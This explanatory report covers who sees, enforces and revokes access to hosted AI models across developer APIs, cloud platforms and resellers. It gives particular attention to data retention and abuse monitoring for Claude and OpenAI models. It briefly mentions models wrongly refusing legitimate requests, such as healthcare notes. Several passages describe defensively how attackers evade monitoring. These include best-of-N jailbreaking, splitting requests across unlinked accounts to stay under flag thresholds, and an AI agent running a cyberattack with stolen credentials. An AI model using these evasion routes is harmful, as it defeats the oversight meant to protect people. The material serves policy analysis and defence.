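# Who controls a hosted AI model once cloud platforms, resellers and apps deliver it

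## How does a hosted model reach its users, and who stands in between?

People use a hosted AI model without having a copy of it. The developer, the company that trained the model, keeps the weights on servers. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and the model cannot run without them. A user's software sends a request over the internet, and the servers run the model and return an answer. The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all work this way. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights. Anyone may download and run them, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

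Whoever runs the servers can in principle read every request, refuse some of them and close an account. Often that is not the developer, or not only the developer. A request to Anthropic's Claude may pass through a cloud company's service, another business's product, an employer's systems, or a reseller that Anthropic never approved, and each of these can take over part of the control that hosting would otherwise give the developer.

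### The argument for keeping the weights

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the case for hosting, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models as its main example. It treats a model's weights as both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer that publishes the weights hands over both, while one that hosts them lets people use the tool but keeps the information. Shevlane compares hosted access to a keycard that opens some rooms and not others.

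Releasing only part of the information does not achieve the same thing, because no amount of it permits the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output they thought was often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either could not run the model or found substitute code online and could use it fully. Published information also spreads, and its publisher cannot withdraw it later.

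Structured access, Shevlane's name for the hosted alternative, needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. Hosting prevents much of this modification and reproduction, since users have no file to alter, and it makes use far easier to control. The developer can write rules, watch for breaches, block the people responsible, limit how much each customer sends, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

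OpenAI restricted how people could use GPT-3. It treated some uses as generally safe (pulling keywords out of a passage), banned others (spam) and judged sensitive ones case by case. Outside businesses could build apps on the model if OpenAI approved them. OpenAI would probably approve a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, but it wanted to keep outsiders from building open-ended chatbots. Because the app's prompts reached OpenAI's servers, OpenAI could in theory notice if the mathematics chatbot began to talk about other things.

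The obvious complaint is that all this gives a great deal of power to companies with something to sell. Shevlane's first reply was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access and leave the developer to apply them, as a shop applies the law on selling alcohol to minors. The second was that publishing the weights would not share out this power, because users would be free to do as they like with the model but would gain no say in how others use it. The second reply is correct, but it doesn't justify an unaccountable host, so the case for hosting depends on the first.

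Both the argument and the complaint describe one company that trains the model, runs the servers, approves the apps and reads the prompts. Shevlane also imagined a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use what. The big cloud companies' model catalogues are now somewhat like that hub, but these companies are businesses with their own customers, and they share decisions about access with the developers whose models they sell.

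### The routes

The most direct route is the developer's own application programming interface (API), the address where a customer's software sends requests. The customer opens an account with the developer, accepts its terms and pays it.

A cloud platform sells access to models under a cloud company's accounts and billing. This can mean two different arrangements, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells both. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the model on infrastructure that Anthropic's staff cannot access, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, and AWS governs the handling of data. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes the other arrangement, in which Anthropic runs the model and sets the rate limits, while AWS supplies the login and the bill. Customers who choose it authorise AWS to transfer their content to Anthropic. The two companies describe their roles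 in this arrangement slightly differently. Anthropic calls itself the processor of prompts and answers and says AWS handles the billing and identity records, whereas AWS calls both companies independent data processors. A business that AWS bills for model access may therefore be sending its prompts to either Amazon or Anthropic.

Google Cloud likewise sells one Claude service that Google manages and one that Anthropic manages. In the Google-managed service, Google decides when to retire an old model, and its dates can differ from Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models on Foundry can run on either Microsoft's Azure infrastructure or Anthropic's, and the other Claude models run only on Anthropic's. Anthropic operates the service in every case, so the location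 of the machines is a poor guide to who controls the service.

A model's developer can keep some control even when a cloud platform runs the service. A Bedrock customer can raise its Claude quota from 2 million to 5 million input tokens (word fragments) a minute without further approval from Anthropic, which implies that a larger increase needs Anthropic's approval.

Many people never deal with a developer or a cloud company. They use the product of an operator, a business that builds on a model and serves its own users. The person or program whose requests reach the model is the end user. The operator holds an account through one of the routes above, and all its users' requests arrive under that account. On Anthropic's API, an operator can attach a profile to each request to show whom it is for, either one person using the app or a company to which the operator resells Claude. According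 to Anthropic's *User Profiles*, the operator supplies the details in the profile and Anthropic does not verify them.

In an enterprise deployment, the end users are an organisation's staff. The organisation may buy a ready-made product such as Claude Enterprise or run a model through its cloud account. With the ready-made product, the employer can also observe how staff use the model. It sets how long staff chats are kept and can retrieve activity records through the Compliance API described in Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

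Routing services offer many developers' models at a single address and forward each request to the right one. They are a kind of relay, a third-party service that can read the requests passing through it and could change them. The reputable ones disclose what they do. If a developer requires a user identity, OpenRouter sends a scrambled one built from whatever identifier the operator supplies. If the operator supplies none, the developer sees all its users as one account, and a block triggered by one user can affect the rest. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar scheme.

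Unofficial relays include shadow APIs, a term used in *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). These services sell access through their own credentials, serve regions where the developer does not sell, and do not disclose their upstream route.

Routes also combine. An app may call a routing service that calls a cloud platform, and then several companies handle a single question.

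### Seeing, enforcing and revoking

Control over a hosted model consists of three functions. Seeing traffic means being able to read prompts and answers and tell whose they are. Enforcing rules means refusing a request or acting against the customer who sent it. Revocation means ending access for an end user, an operator, a region or every user of a model. A developer that serves people through its own app holds all three functions. On the other routes, they are split between different parties.

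The rules start with the developer's usage policy, which sets out what people may use the model for. Contracts pass this policy down the chain. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers direct customers, people who come through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of any product that integrates Claude. It bans some uses outright, such as developing weapons, creating malware and reselling access without authorisation, and allows others, such as medical advice, only under certain conditions. Many of the people it covers will never have read it, so its effect depends on how it is enforced.

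One safeguard is the real-time classifier, an automated filter that judges a request or an answer as it happens and can block it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes one version in which the system holds back the answer while it runs extra checks, and the user sees no text if the request fails them. Abuse monitoring works on stored traffic instead, with software or people looking for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* justifies this monitoring on the grounds that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. For example, someone might split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions.

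Under zero data retention (ZDR), nobody stores the prompts and answers once the model has served the request. Real-time classifiers still run, but abuse monitoring loses most of the data it relies on. Even under ZDR, Anthropic may keep content that its safety systems flag or that the law requires it to keep. For its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, Anthropic makes retention the default on every platform.

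Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, common in banking, verify a customer's identity before or during service. A developer may check an operator thoroughly and still know nothing about the operator's users. OpenAI therefore encourages operators to send a safety identifier, a stable label for each end user, so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt service for everyone else.

Anthropic, AWS and the operator divide the functions when a customer uses Claude Fable 5.2, a Covered Model, in Bedrock. Anthropic wrote the usage policy and made human review a condition of access. AWS stores the prompts and answers and carries out any review, and Anthropic does not receive them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS may also suspend a customer that breaks the applicable terms or policies or does not answer its enquiries, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The operator decides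 which of its users keep their accounts.

### A hospital's chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot for its patients and hires a software firm to build it. The firm uses Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that is not a Covered Model, through its own Bedrock account. A patient logs in and asks whether to stop taking a blood-pressure tablet that makes her dizzy. The firm's software adds its standing instructions and a few lines from her notes, then sends everything to AWS. The entries below show who would ordinarily know what, though contracts would change some of them.

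| Party | Identity | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Knows the hospital, perhaps none of the companies behind it | Her question and the answer, without the firm's instructions | Why she is asking |
| Hospital | The patient, by name and record | Whatever transcripts the firm provides | What the chatbot is for, and whether a clinician checks its advice |
| Software firm | The hospital, and patients by name or code | The full prompt and the answer | What the hospital ordered and how the product works |
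| AWS | The firm, as account holder | Passes through its machines, but AWS ordinarily keeps no copy with this model | What the firm tells it |
| Anthropic | Perhaps the firm, through dealings outside the traffic | None | What the firm or AWS tells it |

Anthropic's policy requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, so the patient should at least know that she is talking to a machine. The disclosure does not have to name Anthropic, Claude or the model, so if the answer harms her, the hospital may be the only place she knows to complain to.

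Her question also falls under a stricter rule. When Claude recommends stopping or adjusting a medication, Anthropic requires a qualified person to meaningfully review the recommendation before it reaches the individual, who must also be told that AI helped produce it. The rule exempts general education and help understanding what a clinician has already advised. If she had asked what the tablet does, the chatbot could have answered without waiting for a review.

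The traffic may not show, however, whether a nurse really reads the draft reply, because that happens inside the hospital. AWS could read every word without finding out, and so could Anthropic if it ran the servers itself. The structured access argument therefore has this limit even without intermediaries, since prompts show what people ask of a model and much less of what they do with the answer. The hospital is best placed to enforce a rule like this one, but it also has a waiting list, which gives it a reason to skip the step.

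When a model wrongly refuses a legitimate request, the cause is harder to trace. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* attributes refusals to the developer's training of the model, the developer's usage policy and the platform's own protections. Its examples of legitimate users who might meet a refusal include healthcare providers who process notes on patients in crisis. A patient would see only that the chatbot would not help. The software firm would have to work out which of these was responsible, and whether Anthropic would grant an exception.

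The hospital can close the patient's account, the firm can stop serving the hospital, and AWS can suspend the firm. AWS holds the firm responsible for what end users type. If AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the address on the firm's account, and it may suspend access if nobody replies. A suspension would disable the chatbot for every hospital the firm serves through that account, even if a single user at one of them caused it.

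Small changes to the set-up can change who holds these powers without changing what the patient sees on screen. With Fable 5.2 instead of Opus 4.8, AWS would by default keep the conversation for up to 30 days and might have staff read it. On Claude Platform on AWS, the prompts would go to Anthropic. A hospital in the United States could hardly use that platform, though, because it is not covered by Anthropic's arrangements for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Anthropic does offer those arrangements on its own API and in Microsoft Foundry.

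## Who can see the prompts and answers on each route?

In the hospital example, who could see the patient's question depended on the software firm's choice of model and cloud. The company that runs the servers has to process the text for the model to answer. Its software may check the text for misuse without keeping any of it. The company may also store the text, let employees read it, or pass it to the model's developer. The table shows what OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud say about storing text by default to catch misuse. These companies revise their terms every few months, so each row gives the date of the wording used.

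| Route | Terms and date | What the host stores | Who may read it | What the developer receives | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI, 6 November 2026 | Prompts, answers and classifier results, up to 30 days | OpenAI | Everything | Customers that OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic's API, most models | Anthropic, May 2026 | Prompts and answers, for a period discussed below | Anthropic | Everything | Customers with a ZDR agreement |
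| Anthropic's API and Claude in Foundry, Covered Models | Anthropic, August 2026 | All prompts and answers, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Everything | Nobody by default |
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | AWS, 23 November 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | No content | No need |
| Bedrock, OpenAI's proprietary models | AWS, 4 November 2026 (European edition) | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's software | No content | Eligible customers, on request |
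| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | AWS, 23 November 2026 | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS, including staff | No content | Customers in the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme |
| Foundry, OpenAI's models | Microsoft, 1 May 2026 | Some flagged prompts and answers, no period given | Authorised Microsoft employees | No content | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme |
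| Google Cloud, most Google models | Google Cloud, 23 November 2026 | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Authorised Google employees | Google is the developer | Customers with a master agreement, by default |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from Anthropic and OpenAI | Google Cloud, 23 November 2026 | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Google's employees, and automated tools of Google and the developer | Analysis of the logs, and for some Claude models the content | Customers that the developer approves |

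### The developers' own APIs

OpenAI's abuse logs cover all use of its API. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can choose between two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves the customer's content out of the logs. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) does the same, and also overrides any request from the customer's software to save an answer for later use. Without ZDR, even for a customer with Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI's Responses API saves answers on OpenAI's servers for at least 30 days so that the software can fetch them again.

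Both exemptions have limits. Even under ZDR, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and holds any suspected image for a person to check. It can also withdraw an exemption for particular models and customers. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it may store and read traffic that its classifiers flag, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must tell the customer in writing first. This notice is fair to an operator with one dangerous user, but it also warns an operator that is itself dangerous.

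A customer's choice of storage location can also reduce what OpenAI sees. For example, a company that wants OpenAI to store its data in Japan must first obtain Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. Either one keeps the company's prompts out of the abuse logs, even if it only cares about where its data is stored.

Anthropic is in the same position as OpenAI on its own API and on the cloud services it runs itself. Its usual retention period for prompts is less clear than OpenAI's, which is 30 days. When Anthropic introduced the 30-day minimum for Covered Models, it told customers without ZDR that nothing would change for them, which suggests that it already kept their data for about that long.

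Anthropic's ZDR covers its main Messages API and Claude Code, its programming assistant, but not its web console, where a customer's staff might try out the same prompts. Under ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can know that a customer's request triggered one even after the request itself is gone. If it flags a session for breaking the rules, it may keep the text for up to two years, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by PhyseaWiki, a reference site on AI.

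### Bedrock's exceptions

AWS says Bedrock has "zero operator access", meaning its staff ordinarily cannot see what customers send and receive. AWS lists exceptions on the abuse-detection page for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for customers in Europe. If a classifier flags traffic to one of OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS stores that traffic for up to 30 days so that software can analyse it later. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are exempt. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. For any model, AWS may also store and review an image that appears to show child sexual abuse, and report it to the authorities.

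AWS stores all traffic for Fable but only flagged traffic for GPT models, which affects what it can review later. If someone asks Fable twenty questions that each look harmless and the twenty-first is flagged, AWS can go back to the first twenty. With a GPT model, it would not have kept them.

The standard, non-European documentation agrees on the main points. AWS's data-retention page of 23 November adds Fable 5.2 to the list and confirms that developers receive no content. It does not name OpenAI's models, but it describes a class of models for which AWS keeps data without human review, and the European rule fits that class. The page allows broader human review of Fable traffic, however, because AWS may review the content "on any request", whether or not a classifier has flagged it. A cautious customer would assume that the broader wording applies.

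Customers choose how much retention they will accept, for a whole region or a single project. If they choose "none", Bedrock blocks every model that requires retention, and an administrator can impose that choice on an entire organisation. AWS may retain less than a customer allows. For example, it stores nothing from Opus 4.8 even in a project that permits human review. Choosing "none" is the only way to guarantee that AWS keeps no copy. If a customer only tells Bedrock not to save an answer for later retrieval, AWS may still keep a copy for safety purposes, which the customer cannot retrieve.

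People who use a finished product may never see these settings. Kiro, AWS's programming tool, runs on Bedrock. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that under Kiro's terms of 1 September 2026, AWS will retain inputs and outputs, and may have people review them, when the user selects certain models. Switching models can therefore change who may read a programmer's code.

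### How Microsoft reviews suspected abuse

Microsoft sells both GPT and Claude models in Foundry, but their prompts go to different companies. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself, without any connection to OpenAI's own services, and OpenAI receives neither prompts nor answers. Claude models are "Non-Microsoft Products" under Microsoft's terms, and Anthropic processes their data. A business that switches from GPT to Claude in Foundry therefore lets Anthropic see its prompts and answers, even if its login stays the same.

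Microsoft says classifiers check each prompt and answer on the models it sells directly, including OpenAI's. They sort any harmful content into categories and rate how severe it is. A second system looks for patterns across the customer's traffic, scoring how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules, known as jailbreaks, raise the score. For example, a user of a homework app built on GPT could raise it by spending an evening trying to trick the app into writing ransomware.

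Microsoft may then review a sample of the flagged traffic. Another AI model normally does the review, and the monitoring system does not store the text that the model reviews. If the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain, authorised Microsoft employees may read the text. They work on specially secured computers, need a manager's approval each time and look up individual requests by number. They can open only traffic that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

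When Microsoft confirms enough abuse, it emails its customer, the company behind the homework app. The company can usually explain what happened or fix the problem. If it does neither, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Microsoft may suspend or end the company's access. The app's user may never hear from Microsoft.

If a customer cannot let Microsoft's staff read its material, it can apply for modified abuse monitoring, which is separate from OpenAI's arrangement of the same name. If Microsoft approves the application, it stops storing the customer's prompts and answers for human review and does not carry out that review. Microsoft offers this only to customers and partners that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, so a small start-up with equally sensitive data may not qualify. It may also apply stricter criteria to some advanced models. An approved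 customer can check a setting in its Azure account to confirm that the storage is off.

Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but doesn't say by how much. Its process suggests that accuracy would fall in doubtful cases, which human reviewers would otherwise settle by reading stored text. Automated review can continue as each request passes through, so Microsoft may still notice severe or repeated abuse and restrict the customer. The homework app's ransomware user might still be flagged, but so might a security teacher who asks similar questions for a class, and no Microsoft employee could read the conversations to tell the two apart. Microsoft may ask the customer to switch human review back on, and refusing raises the risk of suspension.

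### Google Cloud's contracts

On Google Cloud, who can see prompts and answers depends on the customer's contract as well as the model. For most of its own models, Google stores prompts from customers on its standard online terms only if a classifier has found suspicious activity. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this storage by default. Google is stricter with one model, a version of Gemini 4 labelled "Cyber Permissive". It may log that model's prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment, and software analyses them, but by default Google employees do not read the logs of customers with master agreements.

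Google applies stricter rules to models it designates as "Advanced AI". It logs every prompt and answer, and it does not encrypt the logs with keys the customer controls, so a customer cannot make them unreadable by withdrawing a key. A customer is exempt only under zero data retention (ZDR), which the model's developer must approve. The designation covers all versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. It covers recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

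The developer now seems to see more of this traffic than before. In August 2026 Google Cloud listed no OpenAI models in this group and mentioned only its own tools for analysing the logs. By November the list included OpenAI's models, and the "Model Providers" were deploying such tools too. The wording leaves unclear whether those tools run inside Google's systems or whether the logs are sent outside. Google does state explicitly that customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable sharing with Anthropic. AWS also required customers to share their traffic with Anthropic when Fable 5 launched, but it has since dropped that rule. Google's statement of the requirement names only the first versions of the models and may be left over from that period.

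Providers can still store some data from customers who are exempt from abuse monitoring. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that when a model uses Google Search, Google logs its queries for up to three days without the customer's name. When a model uses Google Maps, Google keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. Customers cannot turn off either kind of storage while they use the feature.

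### Usage data without the text

A developer that receives no content may still learn something about how customers use its model. Under its Service Terms of 11 May, AWS (2026) may share information about a customer's use of a third-party model with the model's provider, as long as it leaves out the customer's content. The terms do not list what this information includes, but the volume of use and the customer's name would both seem to qualify.

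The labels that customers attach to their own projects may also fall outside the ban on sharing content. In the same terms, AWS excludes resource identifiers and metadata tags from its definition of customer content, and it advises customers to keep confidential information out of them. If a drug company named a Bedrock project after an unannounced medicine, the ban would not clearly protect that name. Nothing in the terms indicates that AWS actually passes such labels on.

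AWS's terms of 15 June, which ConductAtlas (2026) reproduces, add a more specific clause. Certain Anthropic products and features, such as Claude Code and computer use (which lets Claude operate a computer), put metadata into the requests they send. AWS may tell Anthropic which of this metadata a request contains, so that Anthropic can attribute usage to its products. Anthropic could then work out how much Bedrock traffic comes from Claude Code, which would help it decide which products to invest in. The metadata would be of little use for finding misuse, because it would not show whether a programmer was repairing a payroll system or writing ransomware, and requests from a chatbot that used none of these products would not contain it.

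On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic receives the prompts and answers. AWS may also tell Anthropic about a customer's use of the service, and Anthropic may send account and usage information to AWS.

### One account, many people

A host that stores every prompt may still not know who wrote it. Microsoft groups the text it keeps by Foundry resource, the unit that a customer sets up in its account, and says its abuse monitoring works at that level too. If the homework app's account produces forty flagged requests in a week, the totals would be the same whether one determined person sent them all or forty bored pupils each typed something foolish once. The lone attacker probably deserves a closed account and perhaps a call to the police, while the pupils deserve very little. A reviewer who read the prompts might guess which had happened from their style and timing, but under modified abuse monitoring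 no reviewer reads them.

The operator can usually tell its users apart because they log in. Microsoft offers a separate tool that scores individual users, but it works only if the operator labels each request with a code for the user. Google made similar labels generally available for Gemini on 11 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* (2026). AWS suggests that customers add their own safety systems to identify problematic users.

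The exemptions make this blind spot larger. The customers that can most easily avoid human review are those with a Microsoft account team or a Google master agreement. These are often large businesses, and some probably serve very many people through one account. OpenAI makes any customer with Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR responsible for making sure its users follow the rules. If that customer keeps no records either, nobody can later find out what a particular user asked.

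## Can misuse be detected without keeping customers' data?

When neither the host nor the customer keeps records, the main protection left is the real-time classifier. It can catch someone who asks for working ransomware, but it will probably miss an intruder who asks Claude how a company's login software works, then asks for a script that lists the machines on a network, and the next day wants help repairing code that copies files to another server. System administrators routinely make all of these requests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI has used a similar example, in which each conversation looks like normal research and the attempted cyberattack becomes visible only when someone reads them together.

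An attacker can also get past a filter that keeps no record of earlier prompts by trying repeatedly. In best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic describes in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one will work. If each variation had a 1% chance of getting through, 300 of them would give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that checked each attempt separately would not detect the repetition.

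Real attacks can be more elaborate. Anthropic documented one in September that targeted roughly 50 organisations (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). An AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

### An attacker with ten accounts

Suppose a filter flags 2% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of an ordinary customer's, and staff investigate any account that collects three flags. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes each request is independent. An attacker who sends 100 requests would get two flags on average and have about a 32% chance of getting three or more. Staff would also investigate around 15 out of every 100,000 ordinary customers who send 100 requests.

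If the attacker splits the same 100 requests evenly among ten accounts that nobody can connect, each account has about a 0.09% chance of reaching three flags. The chance that at least one account does so is about 0.9%.

| Who sends 100 requests | Chance of an investigation at three flags | Chance at one flag |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, one account | 32% | 87% |
| Attacker, ten unlinked accounts | 0.9% | 87% |
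| Ordinary customer, one account | 0.015% | 9.5% |

Staff could investigate a customer after a single flag, so an attacker would gain nothing by splitting the requests. But they would also investigate about 9,500 of the 100,000 ordinary customers. If there were ten attackers as well, staff would find about nine of them, and would investigate roughly a thousand innocent accounts for each attacker found.

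Linking the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card or internet address, brings the chance of reaching three flags back to 32%. A provider can do this without storing prompts by keeping only a count of flags, and under ZDR Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results. Counting works less well against an attacker who learns to phrase requests so that the filter flags only 0.5% of them, because the chance of reaching three flags on a single account then drops to about 1.4%.

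Stored text helps detect this more careful attacker, because software can recheck requests that raised no flag at the time. It may find that one account asked about the same hospital's login page forty times, or that two accounts pasted in the same malicious code.

### The rule for Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and named them its first Covered Models. Anthropic uses this label for models whose abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, substantially exceed those of earlier generations and create a higher risk if misused. The two share an underlying model. Fable has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic added the 5.1 versions to the list on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November.

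The rule for these models required every prompt and answer to be kept for 30 days, on every platform. It affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or through a cloud platform. They could keep ZDR for older models if they separated that work from their work with the models covered by the rule. On Anthropic's own platform, this meant turning on retention for one workspace, and in Foundry it meant opening a second Azure subscription.

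Bedrock customers faced a bigger change. With every earlier model, their prompts had stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Fable 5 worked with only one retention setting, "provider_data_share", which sent prompts and answers to Anthropic. AWS told customers that Anthropic required the 30 days of storage and human review. At the bottom of the launch post, it also warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary", as the security research firm Securosis pointed out.

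In its help page for the launch, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic instead told Bedrock customers that retained data would stay in their AWS environment. A customer who checked both companies' pages that week would have found opposite answers about whether the data would stay there. AWS now keeps the text and Anthropic receives none of it, which matches what Anthropic wrote in June.

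### The privacy objection and Anthropic's reply

Securosis argued that the change removed the main reason to use Bedrock. Companies had chosen it so their prompts would stay with AWS, which they already trusted with everything else. Without that, Bedrock was the same service Anthropic sells directly, "with fewer features".

Regulated firms such as banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The article overstates the legal obstacle when it says that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European data-protection law. The GDPR allows a company to store personal data if it has a lawful basis and keeps the data no longer than it needs to. But a firm can have good reasons to refuse storage that the law allows.

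Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later listed some of these reasons. A company that adds another supplier to handle its sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug safety reports. If a law firm's prompt contains a client's confession, an Anthropic reviewer who reads it is an outsider, however careful.

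Anthropic replied that it could not find some kinds of misuse any other way. It had seen attempts ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, and some involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials. A thief who uses a bank's login looks like the bank until someone notices unusual activity on the account, which requires a record of its normal activity. Anthropic also denied that it wanted the data for training, and said it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission.

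Anthropic also limited its own staff's access to conversations. Under the June wording, employees could open a conversation only if Anthropic's systems flagged potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read the conversations using tools that prevented copying or downloading, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. By October the wording was looser in places. It gave a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when a review could happen, and it no longer mentioned the tools that prevented copying. It also allowed storage beyond 30 days after an automated flag, whereas the June wording had reserved longer storage for safety investigations and legal duties.

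This reply gives a good reason for somebody to keep the text for a while, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to be the one keeping it, or that its employees have to be able to read it. It is also hard to judge how much the text helps, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how many attacks were found in stored prompts after single-request filters had missed them. The drawback for customers was much easier to see, and OpenAI noticed it too. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system that it said would find patterns of misuse while preserving ZDR. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) described this as a competitive wedge against Anthropic. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a change of course.

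### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1, and opened a public beta on 23 November. Under EFS, the customer keeps the text, and software from Anthropic or the cloud platform searches it for misuse.

When a bank's programmers use Fable 5.2 to write and test code, for example, the real-time classifiers still check each prompt. The prompts and answers then go into storage, such as Amazon S3, in the bank's own cloud account. The bank encrypts them with its own key, decides which employees may open them, and logs who does. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy once the text is there.

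Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of this stored traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. They may also detect an agent going beyond what its user wanted, such as by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

If the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case, a report that contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can feed the case into the system it already uses for security alerts, then open the relevant transcripts in its own storage. After reviewing them, the team reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

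Anthropic runs the misuse detection on its own platform and on Claude Platform on AWS. AWS runs it on Bedrock, and Google runs it on its own Claude service; in both cases the data never leaves that company's environment. Pogorelec reported in late November that Foundry support was still to come. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data.

Large American banks helped design this system. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk worked on it with Anthropic for months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. They wanted to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what data automated review could cover, and when a person could look at it. The centre's members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo.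 It is a little uncomfortable that the customers to be monitored helped write the terms of the monitoring. On the other hand, banks have spent decades watching their own staff for fraud and probably know more about it than Anthropic does.

Customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack noted, so CX Today's headline about Anthropic dropping its retention requirement goes too far. The claim that EFS offers the same privacy as ZDR also needs qualifying. Under EFS, unlike ordinary ZDR, the text stays in the customer's storage, where a hacker could steal it or a court could demand it from the customer, and software controlled by another company reads it. Another archive may matter little to a bank that already stores millions of confidential records, but a small clinic that chose ZDR to avoid having an archive benefits less from the change.

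*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* proposes that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should be able to learn where the provider stores it, how long it stays there and what happens to it. EFS makes the storage location clear. It also bars provider staff from reading the conversations and anyone from using them to train models or classifiers. The ban on training reduces safety, because a classifier that missed an attack at one bank cannot be trained on that bank's transcripts.

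It is less clear how far back the software can look. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, and Anthropic's announcement does not give the length of the rolling window. A customer that deleted everything after a day would leave the software very little to compare. If the software can read the archive only while the customer lets it use the encryption key, a customer could also end the monitoring by withdrawing the key. Google's logs of Advanced AI models avoid this problem because customers do not control the key. Under EFS, someone would have to notice that the monitoring had stopped and be willing to switch off the model.

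### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) also lets software compare many requests without OpenAI's employees seeing any of them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two places where the text could be stored. With zero data retention (ZDR), it stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. Alternatively, OpenAI stores it, encrypted with a key that the customer holds and OpenAI's employees do not. OpenAI's existing exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse applies in both cases.

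The biggest difference from EFS is what happens after an alert. The customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives its category and severity, such as "cyberattack" and "high", which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. If the customer thinks the alert is wrong, it can investigate in its own records and choose to send OpenAI the relevant parts. Under EFS, Anthropic says, flags go directly to the customer, whose staff handle them from there.

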